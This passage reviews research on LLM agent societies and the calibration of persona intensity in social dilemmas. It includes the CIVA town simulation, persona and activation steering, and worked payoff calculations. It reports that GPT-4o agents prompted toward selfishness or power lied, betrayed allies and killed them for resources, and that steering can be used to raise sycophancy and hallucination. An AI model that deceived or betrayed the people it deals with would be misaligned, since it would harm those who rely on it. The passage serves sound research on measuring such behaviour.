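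CIVA has 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, and three workplaces. Each resident starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about one unit a day and dies if it runs out. Every day, residents look around, exchange messages and act. Those who work at the same place share its output equally. Residents can also explore, spend resources to bring in a newcomer, give resources away, propose a merger of two workplaces, or attack someone. An attack is more likely to succeed the richer the attacker is relative to the victim. A successful attack kills the victim and gives the attacker all its resources, and the attacker loses nothing if the attack fails. A run lasts 50 or 100 days, and the main measure is the average population as a share of the starting population.

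### Strengthening and removing a value

The prompts use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions for each, one to strengthen the value and one to remove it. A resident with strengthened benevolence cares about the welfare of those close to it, while the prompt that removes benevolence reads "You act with indifference toward others' needs" and directs the resident to pursue its own advantage.

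"Removing" a value therefore means assigning its opposite. The second benevolence prompt describes a selfish persona, and the prompt that removes power tells residents to value equality and fairness. Only the default residents, who get no description, lack an assigned value. The prompt puts the description under the heading "role" and orders residents, in capitals, never to act out of character, although Zhang and colleagues write that they added no persona information.

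To check the descriptions, Zhang and colleagues gave the model two values questionnaires. These are GPT-4o's average scores on the first, which runs from 1 to 6:

| Value | Default | Strengthened | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |

For all ten values, the model scored at least 5.89 when the value was strengthened and at most 1.27 when it was removed. The prompts push the model to the ends of the scale, so CIVA has no intermediate intensity levels. The check is also fairly easy to pass, because a model that has just read that it values power only needs to repeat this when asked.

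GPT-4o's default benevolence score is so high that strengthening the value adds less than half a point, while removing it takes away more than four. A larger effect from removing benevolence may therefore just reflect the larger change in score. For power, the size of the change depends on the questionnaire, because the default score is 44% of the way up the first scale but 71% of the way up the second.

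Zhang and colleagues also tested whether related values moved in the directions that Schwartz's theory predicts. Between 47% and 51% did, depending on the model and questionnaire. The researchers call this consistency high, but about half would match the predictions by chance. A prompt written to change one value may therefore change several others unpredictably.

### The values that mattered

The first experiment gave all 25 residents the same description and tested each description in three runs. Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept it low throughout, and conformity made almost no difference. When residents rejected tradition, they accepted newcomers more readily, and the population boomed briefly before levelling off.

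Residents who rejected power also did badly. They enforced equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand, and their population kept falling. Both extremes of the power setting did harm, and the best setting may lie between them.

In the logs, two residents repeatedly exchanged small gifts when the prompts strengthened benevolence. When the prompts removed benevolence, one resident gave another a unit to strengthen their alliance and later attacked that resident with the message "Sorry, it's just business." In a town where residents were prompted to value power, one invited a neighbour to join an attack on a third party and then attacked the neighbour.

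Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label such behaviour and found that betrayal and deception both correlated at 0.87 with strengthened power. The residents didn't have to come up with lying or joint attacks by themselves, although the researchers describe the behaviour as emerging without further instruction. The instructions for writing messages include the statement that information "may be true or false", and one of the sample messages is a request for help with an attack.

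### Changing how many residents hold a value

The second experiment varied how common benevolence, power and tradition were among residents. Each resident had a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of receiving the value's description, and those who didn't receive it kept GPT-4o's default behaviour. These towns had 15 residents, with three runs per level.

When benevolence is removed from 25% of residents, about four are completely selfish and eleven behave as usual. An abrupt change in outcomes as this share rises therefore shows how many selfish residents a town can survive, not how one agent responds to a more selfish prompt.

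Zhang and colleagues report abrupt changes in average population near 25% prevalence for removed benevolence and near 75% for added power. In their appendix, however, they put the change for benevolence and tradition at around 50%. They also describe the population under added power as approaching zero at around 50%, which would leave little room for a further drop at 75%. With strengthened benevolence, they report that the average population nearly doubled between 75% and 100%.

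The design is too coarse to show where the tipping points are. The levels are 25 percentage points apart, with only three runs at each. If residents drew their descriptions independently, a town at 25% would usually have two to six residents with the value. Fixing the exact number of such residents, from 0 to 15, and running each case many times would give a much clearer answer.

The evidence for a threshold in population size is better. In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues gave half of the residents a description and started towns with between 3 and 33 residents. They estimated whether a town of each size tended to grow or shrink, and found a level at which the population settled and a lower one below which it tended to collapse. The gap between the two levels was 19.0 residents by default, 21.4 when half rejected tradition, 11.2 when half rejected power and 5.4 when half rejected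 benevolence. In the last case, six deaths could take a settled town below the lower level.

### How the rules of the town can cause a collapse

Some of this abruptness may come from the town's economy. A workplace with $n$ workers produces its capacity multiplied by an efficiency of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

The three workplaces have a total capacity of 25 units. If 25 residents spread out evenly, each workplace has 8.33 workers and an efficiency of 0.67. The town then produces about 17 units a day but needs about 25. Each resident loses a third of a unit per day, so average savings of 8 units last 24 days. Perfectly kind residents would also starve unless they organised their work better.

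Mergers can solve the problem because they pool capacity. The next table follows from the formula, assuming that workers always spread out evenly:

| Workplaces | Output with 25 residents | Population the town can feed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.7 | about 6 |
| Two | 21.9 | about 17 |
| One | 24.9 | about 25 |

The default towns settled at a population of at least 19, so they must have done better than they would have by spreading evenly over three workplaces. They probably merged workplaces or crowded into the one with the largest capacity.

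In the prevalence experiment, a single merger could decide whether the 15 residents survived. If total capacity was still 25, merging three workplaces into two would raise output from 10.6 units to 15.3, just above the 15 they needed. A merger requires someone to propose it and others to fund it. If a selfish minority made this slightly less likely, some towns that would otherwise have survived indefinitely would starve within a month.

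Even without mergers, survival time rises faster and faster as income approaches 1 unit a day. A resident with 8 units of savings lasts 20 days on an income of 0.6 units a day, 40 days on 0.8 and 80 days on 0.9, and never starves on 1. A steady improvement in how residents share work can therefore appear as a sudden jump in survival time.

Zhang and colleagues chose the efficiency formula to make residents gather in groups that were large enough but not overcrowded. With their settings, however, every additional worker lowers the others' pay. A lone worker earns 18% of the workplace's capacity, while six workers earn 8.3% each and 25 earn 4%. A resident who kills a colleague gains the victim's savings and a larger share of future output.

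The attack rule makes this worse because winning one attack makes the next more likely to succeed. When two residents have 8 units each, an attack succeeds half the time. A successful attacker then has 16 units, and its next attack on a resident with 8 is more than 99.9% likely to succeed. A resident that attacked every day could kill the other 14 in about 15 days, if it could reach them all and nobody fought back. One such resident is only 7% of the community, so the tipping points reported for GPT-4o depend on how often its selfish residents attack.

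Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Under the pay rule alone, the town's population would settle at only one level, because incomes rise as the population falls. The lower level, below which towns collapse, must come from something else, such as attacks or failed mergers. Zhang and colleagues also ran a town with 100 residents and a maximum output of 100. If it still had three workplaces and the same formula, 33 workers at each would bring efficiency above 99.9%, so there would be almost no shortage. The population still declined when everyone rejected benevolence.

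### A control with scripted residents

Replacing GPT-4o with simple programs would help to separate the effects of the rules from those of the model. One type of program could be written to work, help neighbours who are about to starve and never attack. The other could be written to work, never give anything away and attack whenever its odds of winning are better than even. An experimenter could run every mixture of the two hundreds of times with almost no computing power, whereas the 312 runs by Zhang and colleagues used about 1.3 billion tokens.

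If the scripted town collapsed at about the same prevalence, the rules alone could explain the tipping point. If its population declined smoothly, the abrupt change would more likely come from how the GPT-4o residents react to each other, for example by retaliating or by refusing to fund mergers after a betrayal.

A second version could test intensity by giving all residents the same program and raising their daily chance of attacking from 0 to 100% in small steps. I expect the town would collapse suddenly at some point, because one successful attacker quickly becomes unbeatable. The outcome would then be all-or-none, even though each resident's behaviour varied by degree.

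### When the strategies contain the threshold

In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, every contribution adds the same amount to the group's total. An abrupt change in welfare must therefore come from the players' strategies.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. The third game, besides the public goods and common-pool resource games, was a collective risk game, in which everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players contribute. To measure how cooperative the strategies were, Willis and colleagues ran them against every possible history of a four-player game with seven rounds:

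| Model and attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common-pool resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude, Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini, Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini, Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT, Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT, Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

Most strategies depend on what the others do, so these rates aren't fixed tendencies. The GPT program closest to the Collective average contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. The program closest to the Selfish average keeps its unit at first, starts contributing after two rounds in which at least half of the others contributed, and keeps its unit again in the last round.

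Mixing just these two programs in groups of four over 20 rounds gives the following results, worked out from their code:

| Collective players out of four | Contributions, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 100% |

A single Collective player contributes once and then stops. Two Collective players keep each other contributing, and the Selfish players soon join them. This difference comes entirely from the requirement that half the group contribute.

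With the full sets of strategies, groups using Claude's or GPT's programs lost much of their welfare when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well in the public goods game even when every strategy was Selfish, because Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely to contribute in the first round. But in the common-pool resource game, Gemini's groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare when every strategy was Collective. In the collective risk game, groups did best when about half of the strategies were Collective, since contributions beyond the required number are wasted.

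The use of four synonyms for each attitude also unintentionally showed that words experimenters treat as equivalent can act as different levels of intensity. In all three models and all three games, the strategies written for "collective" were closer to the Selfish strategies than were those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". In the common-pool game, they were closer to the Selfish strategies than to those for the other three synonyms. In the other two games, "altruistic" produced the strategies furthest from the Selfish ones in every model.

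### What happens when people copy success

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In every generation, users play four games, compare their earnings with those of a random other user and may copy that user's choice. Higher earnings make copying more likely, but even the largest possible difference raises the probability only to 73%. Occasionally a user switches model or attitude at random. After 2,000 generations, the averages were as follows:

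| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Some small groups consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and their high earnings encourage others to copy them. This rarely happens in groups of 64, where Collective users nearly always share their gains with Selfish ones. Users also copied each other's choice of model, and in the collective risk game with large groups, 80% of the population ended up using GPT with the Selfish attitude. The prevalence of selfishness is therefore an outcome of the simulation, whereas in CIVA the experimenter sets it.

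The simulation leaves out several things that might help cooperation. Players are anonymous, can't communicate and can't revise their strategies during a game. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

### Do models fall into types without a persona?

In a mixed town, residents without an assigned value keep their model's default tendencies. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, compared such defaults in a society of 225 agents. The agents live in nine neighbourhoods with space for 50 each and repeatedly decide whether to move. Residents are most satisfied when their neighbourhood is half full, so everyone could be fully satisfied with 25 agents in each. But residents are more satisfied in a neighbourhood that is over half full than in one that is under half full by the same amount,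 so agents are tempted to move to places that are already too full.

The agents have no persona, and their prompt asks them to consider both their own reward and the total. Li and colleagues sort six models into two types. "Adaptive Egoists" put themselves first but become more altruistic when they can read a public message board, while "Altruistic Optimizers" serve the group in either case. In this table, altruistic moves raise the total without benefiting the mover, and egoistic moves lower it without harming the mover:

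| Model | Claimed type | Total satisfaction, no board | Altruistic moves, no board | Egoistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, with board | Egoistic moves, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Egoist | 86% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| o3-mini | Egoist | 86% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Egoist | 93% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Optimizer | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
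| DeepSeek-R1 | Optimizer | 100% | 51.9% | 22.2% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Optimizer | 100% | 53.8% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |

The models clearly differ, and the three optimizers always reached the best possible total. The evidence that the models fall into two types is much weaker. Without the board, Qwen made no egoistic moves, while 22% of the moves by DeepSeek-R1, supposedly an altruist, were egoistic. With the board, Qwen made more altruistic moves than DeepSeek-V3.1. o3-mini never made an altruistic move, so it fits the description of an egoist but hardly that of an adaptive one.

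The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Li and colleagues told agents to consider how their moves would affect others' decisions, o1-mini made no egoistic moves, and without a message board its total rose from 86% to 94%.

Some percentages may also be based on very few moves. Gemini's 53.8% altruistic moves and 38.5% moves that benefited everyone would be consistent with 7 and 5 moves out of 13. With a total that small, a couple of different decisions would change the percentages considerably.

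The division may look sharper than the difference in underlying preferences because some choices involved only tiny sacrifices or gains for the agent. In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 units of its own satisfaction to increase that of others by 1.42. Under the utility rule used in the earlier games, any agent with a social value orientation above 0.8° would do this. An o1-mini agent gained 0.02 by reducing others' satisfaction by 1.46, which only an agent below 0.8° would do. Two agents at 0° and 2° would therefore fall into opposite categories despite having almost the same preferences. The same o1-mini agent later refused to make a larger sacrifice of 0.52 to increase others' satisfaction by 0.92, as would any agent below 29.5°.

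### Communities with graded traits

An experimenter can also give each member of a community a different degree of the same trait. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 104 agents and drew their scores for traits such as empathy and altruism from bell curves based on human data. They put each agent's scores in its prompt. The agents then rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, recycle and share information.

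GPT-4o's average rating was 4.13, close to the human average of 4.23. Altruism was the trait that best predicted the ratings for both GPT-4o and people, while empathy was the best predictor for DeepSeek-V3. This ranking of traits doesn't show whether the ratings rose gradually with the assigned scores or jumped at some point. The agents also only stated their intentions and didn't have to give anything up.

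## Measuring and calibrating the intensity of a prompt

An altruism score or a label such as "level 3 of 5" in a prompt does not correspond to a fixed degree of selfish or generous behaviour. On the Dark Factor ladder, for example, one step reduced fair offers by 35 percentage points and another by only 1. Calibration means measuring what each setting produces, so that an experimenter can choose the one that gives the intended degree of behaviour. The result can differ depending on whether the experimenter uses a questionnaire, a rating of the model's writing or a choice in a game.

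### Levels of a trait on a questionnaire

*SAC* (Specific Attribute Control; Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tries to define the levels of a personality trait more precisely. It divides a trait's intensity into five factors: how often the trait appears (frequency), how deeply the person feels it (depth), how easily something triggers it (threshold), how much effort goes into expressing it, and how willing the person is to act on it.

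In a social dilemma, frequency could be the share of rounds in which an agent defects, depth the amount it takes, and threshold the temptation it needs before it defects. An agent that overfishes slightly every month behaves differently from one that empties the lake once, even if both are "moderately greedy". However, each SAC prompt sets one overall level from 1 to 5 rather than a level for each factor, and lists adjectives for every level. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The prompt then asks a question about one factor, such as how often the model cheers people up, with answers from 1 to 5.

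Chittem and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 16 traits. Scores for the chosen trait were much lower than in the models' default answers at level 1, about the same at level 3 and much higher at level 5. Chittem and colleagues describe this as smooth control along a continuous scale, but they didn't test levels 2 and 4.

A model could also produce this pattern by repeating the number in the prompt. Claude's default score for warmth was 3.2. If it answered every question with the stated level, its score would change by −2.2 at level 1, −0.2 at level 3 and +1.8 at level 5. Repetition can't explain why related traits moved in sensible directions. Raising warmth, for instance, lowered distrust and reserve. That is evidence that the models used the meaning of the trait, but it also means that changing one trait in an experiment may change others.

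The default scores depended heavily on the questionnaire. Claude's distrust score was 1.5 out of 5 when it rated how accurately short statements described it, but 3.8 on the SAC questions. Neither score measures how often Claude would defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and Chittem and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not capture deeper behavioural tendencies.

### Calibrating a setting inside the model

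In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out a full calibration, but they changed the models' activations instead of their prompts. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Activation steering alters them while the model writes, usually by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers obtain by comparing, for example, altruistic answers with selfish ones. Multiplying the vector by a larger coefficient strengthens the change. Jin and colleagues instead trained a small network that moves the activations towards a described trait, with an adjustable strength.

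Jin and colleagues first measured each trait at 13 strengths, using ten answers to each of ten questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. They then fitted the closest curve to the scores that never falls, which turns any local dip into a flat stretch. To request a score of 60, they read off the strength at which the curve reaches 60, then tested that strength on ten new questions.

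The experiment covered seven traits, including sycophancy, evil and apathy, with requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each. This made 28 targets per model:

| Model | Targets within reach | Average error on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 | 4.7 points |

Gemma's lower error covers only half of the targets, so it doesn't show that Gemma is the most controllable model. The method could only strengthen a trait, so it couldn't meet most requests for optimism, which were below the models' scores without steering. Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. When Jin and colleagues requested a score of 80 for hallucination, Qwen's answers averaged 61.

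Calibration worked much better for sycophancy in Qwen. Requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, with steps of 19 to 24 points, close to the 20 requested. The steering strengths needed were far from evenly spaced (0.40, 1.11, 1.49 and 2.20). After Jin and colleagues trained the steering network further, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so an experimenter who changes the model or the steering network has to calibrate again.

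An average of 60 doesn't mean that each answer scores 60. Jin and colleagues published some individual answers, including four from Llama to a user who claims that smartphones have made people worse at dealing with boredom:

| Requested sycophancy | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten questions | 10 | 38 | 61 | 78 |
| One answer to the smartphone question | 15 | 83 | 86 | 84 |

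The average score rises steadily, but individual answers jump from almost no sycophancy to a great deal. If every answer scored either 10 or 85, the average would be 38 when about 37% of answers scored 85. Four answers are too few to show whether this pattern is typical, but a moderate average can come from a mix of extreme answers, so a researcher who wants moderate agents has to calibrate with the full distribution of scores as well as the average.

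The scores in this experiment come from a model's judgement of short texts, not from agents playing a social dilemma. A text can sound generous without describing a generous choice.

### Steering in games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both ratings and choices. They derived a steering vector for altruism from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then applied it at different strengths in six games. In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 out of $100 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3. In a game where the player had cost someone $100 and could pay compensation, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only 50%, so a strength calibrated to double the rating would not double the payment.

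Steering away from altruism was less reliable. Gifts fell slightly as the steering strength was lowered to −2, but rose again at stronger negative settings. A fitted curve that never falls as strength increases would flatten this range and hide the reversal. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. If so, experimenters would need to calibrate selfish and generous settings separately.

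Sun and Zhang also made a vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. This vector changed the model's predictions about other players more than the first vector did, so an agent's own altruism and its expectations of others are at least partly separate. The distinction could help in interpreting results from the prisoner's dilemma, where a persona that makes an agent cooperate less may have changed either its altruism or its expectations.

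*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* steered the Big Five traits of Mistral-Nemo in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Raising agreeableness had the largest effects. The median rate of cooperation with a partner that always defected rose from 0 to 44%. With a random partner, the median forgiveness rate rose from 0 to 75%, while retaliation fell from 100% to 25%. When the players could announce their moves, agreeable agents also lied less. With an altruistic partner, the median rate at which the agent's action contradicted its announcement fell from 70% to 0.

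These are large effects on actual choices, but the experiment used only one steering strength in each direction, 3.5, chosen to maximise the effect. With the unsteered model, this gives three points per trait. A median of 44% is intermediate, but without weaker settings we can't tell whether the rate climbs to that value gradually or jumps.

A setting that works in one game may also fail in another. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* applied a steering vector from the dictator game to a trust game, where an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player. The average investment rose from 16% of the investor's money to 43% with positive steering and fell to 3% with negative steering. The vector therefore had the expected direction of effect in the second game, but this test too used only one strength in each direction.

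*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing the strength of one vector gradually raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (a correlation of 0.93). In the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone, the same increase gradually made players less likely to choose the stag (a correlation of −0.82). In Battle of the Sexes, where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, moderate strengths had no graded effect.

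### Separating preferences from errors

An agent's choices reflect both what it values and how consistently it acts on those values. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating lowers its own expected payoff by 1.5 points and raises its partner's by 3.5. Under the logit rule, a purely selfish agent with a precision λ of 0.27 cooperates 40% of the time, but only by mistake. An agent with a precision of 1 and a social value orientation of 17° cooperates just as often because it gives its partner's payoff about 30% of the weight of its own.

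Researchers who test only one set of payoffs could mistake a confused selfish agent for a moderately prosocial one. Changing the payoffs can separate the two. If cooperating still takes 1.5 points from the agent but now gives its partner 10.5, the confused selfish agent continues to cooperate 40% of the time, but the prosocial agent's rate rises to 84%.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate values and errors together. They assume that an agent values an outcome according to

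$$U = \frac{\theta_m M + \theta_{env}E - \theta_{eq}|X-Y|}{10}, \quad\text{where}\quad M = X + \theta_a(Y - X)$$

Here $X$ is the agent's total payoff, $Y$ is the partner's, $M$ is a weighted average of the two, and $E$ is an environmental outcome. The weight on money is $\theta_m$, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight given to the partner's payoff, so an agent with $\theta_a = 0$ is purely selfish and one with $\theta_a = 0.5$ treats both players equally. The agent dislikes inequality if $\theta_{eq}$ is positive and seeks it if $\theta_{eq}$ is negative. The three weights $\theta_m$, $|\theta_{eq}|$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to one.

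Five further parameters describe departures from the best choice. Precision measures how reliably the agent picks actions with a higher value, and a discount factor reduces the importance of later rounds. The agent may also look only one round ahead with probability ω, tend to repeat its last action, or choose completely at random with probability ε. In these games it has 11 possible actions per round, so the probability of action $a$ is

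$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from planning to the end of the game and $p_{\text{one}}$ from looking one round ahead. Both already include precision and the tendency to repeat. The estimation gives more credit to sets of parameters that make the observed choices more likely.

Abels and colleagues applied this model to a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool resource game, with 500 scenarios for each. The scenarios varied the payoffs, starting inequality and number of rounds, which makes it possible to tell preferences from errors. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so a persona could do little to change what the agent expected of its partner. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played the games under 24 different personas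 and also without one.

The estimates matched the personas well at the extremes. The average $\theta_a$ was 0.05 for personas that cared only about their own money and 0.93 for those that cared only about others' money. But personas with an intended $\theta_m$ of 1/3 and 1/2 had nearly the same average estimates, 0.471 and 0.484. The overall correlations between intended and estimated weights were still between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, so, as with the step-like models earlier, a high correlation doesn't show that the intermediate levels work.

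The prompts may explain part of this compression. They described priorities in words, without giving a fraction. An intended weight of 1/3 meant the persona cared about three goals, and a weight of 1/2 meant it cared about two. The averages also combined personas that differed in other ways. Stating in the prompt how much of one payoff to give up for another might separate the two levels better.

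Questionnaire-style tasks were a poor basis for calibration. Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of choices of the kind economists use to measure preferences, including SVO allocations. Without a persona, all three models appeared to value their partner's money about as much as their own, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. The gap remained in final-round choices, so difficulty with planning ahead can't fully explain it.

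Without refitting, estimates from one game predicted choices in a new game about as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its persona perfectly, and often more accurately. Exceptions included a persona that cared only about the environment, whose estimated environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues caution that their method doesn't guarantee a unique division between preferences and errors. They used only one wording per persona, so some estimates could reflect particular phrases.

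### Building a calibrated ladder of prompts

The same steps can work for a system prompt. An experimenter first writes a ladder of prompts that use the same sentence and differ only in the degree of selfishness. The sentence should not mention amounts or actions from the game, since a model could copy them. Any sample answers should be the same at all levels and should not favour one choice. The experimenter also needs several wordings of the whole ladder and should keep some aside for the final test.

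The first game should give a moderate agent a reason to act moderately. Suppose two players each harvest up to 100 units of a shared resource, and each unit is worth 150 points minus the total number harvested. The partner always takes 50, and the prompt says so. If the agent gives the partner's payoff a weight of $w$ relative to its own, its best harvest $x$ maximises

$$x(100-x) + w\cdot 50(100-x), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = 50 - 25w$$

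A selfish agent takes 50 units, and an agent that values both payoffs equally takes 25. Each weight on the other player's payoff between these two produces a different harvest, unlike in the dictator game, where an agent with constant weights gives all or nothing.

Now suppose the prompt states selfishness as a number from 0 to 100, and a model produces these average harvests (all invented):

| Stated selfishness | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
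|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harvest | 27 | 31 | 29 | 35 | 45 | 49 |
| Fitted harvest | 27 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 49 |

The fitted harvest cannot decrease as stated selfishness rises, so the fit replaces the harvests of 31 and 29 with their average. At a stated selfishness of 50, the fitted harvest is 32.5, which corresponds to a weight of 0.7 on the partner's payoff, even though 50 sounds like the midpoint. This ladder of prompts cannot produce harvests below 27 or above 49.

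To get an agent with a weight of 0.4, the experimenter needs a harvest of 40. That is halfway between the fitted values at 60 and 80, so the prompt should state 70. A ladder of adjectives has no such setting, and the experimenter would have to write another description and measure it. The next table also includes a more generous and a more selfish agent:

| Wanted weight | Wanted harvest | Number in prompt | Harvest with new wordings (invented) | Prediction with a partner known to cooperate | Prediction with a partner known to defect |
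|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 32 | 48 | 33 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.40 | 40 | 70 | 38 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 0.16 | 46 | 85 | 46 | Defect | Defect |

With the new wordings, harvests differ from their targets by an average of one unit. This test would also reveal a sudden switch between 60 and 80, because the harvest at 70 would then probably be close to 35 or 45. The experimenter also needs to check that individual runs stay near 40 units and don't split between 30 and 50.

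The last two columns use the standard prisoner's dilemma as the second game. An agent should cooperate with a known cooperator if it puts a weight above 2/3 on the partner's payoff, and with a known defector if that weight is above 1/4. The middle agent's weight falls between these thresholds, so it should cooperate only with the defector, where cooperating gives up less of its own payoff and adds more to the partner's. Many models might do the reverse and copy the partner's move. In that case the number in the prompt would still control harvests, but it wouldn't set a constant weight on the partner's payoff, and the experimenter would need to calibrate it separately for the prisoner's dilemma.

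Even a perfectly consistent agent behaves differently when the payoffs change, so the test should not require the same percentage of selfish behaviour in both games.

### Comparing the effects of values and rules

Calibration is also needed to tell whether a group's outcome depends more on its members' values or on the rules of the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied a rule in a ten-round public goods game, multiplying the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Cooperation increased with the multiplier for Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT, in both English and Vietnamese. An experimenter could add selfish and generous personas to such a game and compare their effect with the multiplier's, but the result would depend on which personas and multipliers were chosen.

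A consistent agent in a group of four shows how large this problem can be. Using the same utility rule, with a weight of tan θ on each other player's payoff, the agent contributes when its angle is above 41.3° at a multiplier of 1.1, 18.4° at 2.0 and 7.2° at 2.9. This gives the following choices:

| Social value orientation | Multiplier 1.1 | Multiplier 2.0 | Multiplier 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
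| 20° | Keeps | Contributes | Contributes |
| 40° | Keeps | Contributes | Contributes |
| 60° | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |

The choice of angles can change an experiment's conclusion about the same agent, even when the analysis is correct. At multipliers of 1.1 and 2.9, an experimenter who compares 20° with 40° will find that only the rules matter, while one who compares 0° with 60° will find that only values matter.

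Shares of variance have the same problem, since adding more extreme personas increases the share that personas explain. *The Story Shapes the Agent* found that narratives mattered far more than personas, but this result is specific to the narratives and personas it tested.

One solution is to choose end points that mean something outside the experiment. For values, these could be angles common among people, such as the 8° and 37° in Saponara and colleagues' sample. For rules, they could be changes that an institution is able to make. Moving the agent from 8° to 37° does not affect its choice at a multiplier of 1.1 or 2.9 but changes it at 2.0, so the experimenter would need to report the effect at each multiplier instead of a single average.

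Another solution is to express both effects in the same unit. Raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 2.0 lowers the angle at which the agent starts contributing by 22.9°, and raising it from 2.0 to 2.9 lowers it by another 11.2°. For language models, an experimenter would have to use a calibrated ladder of prompts to measure how much added selfishness each increase in the multiplier can offset while contributions stay the same.
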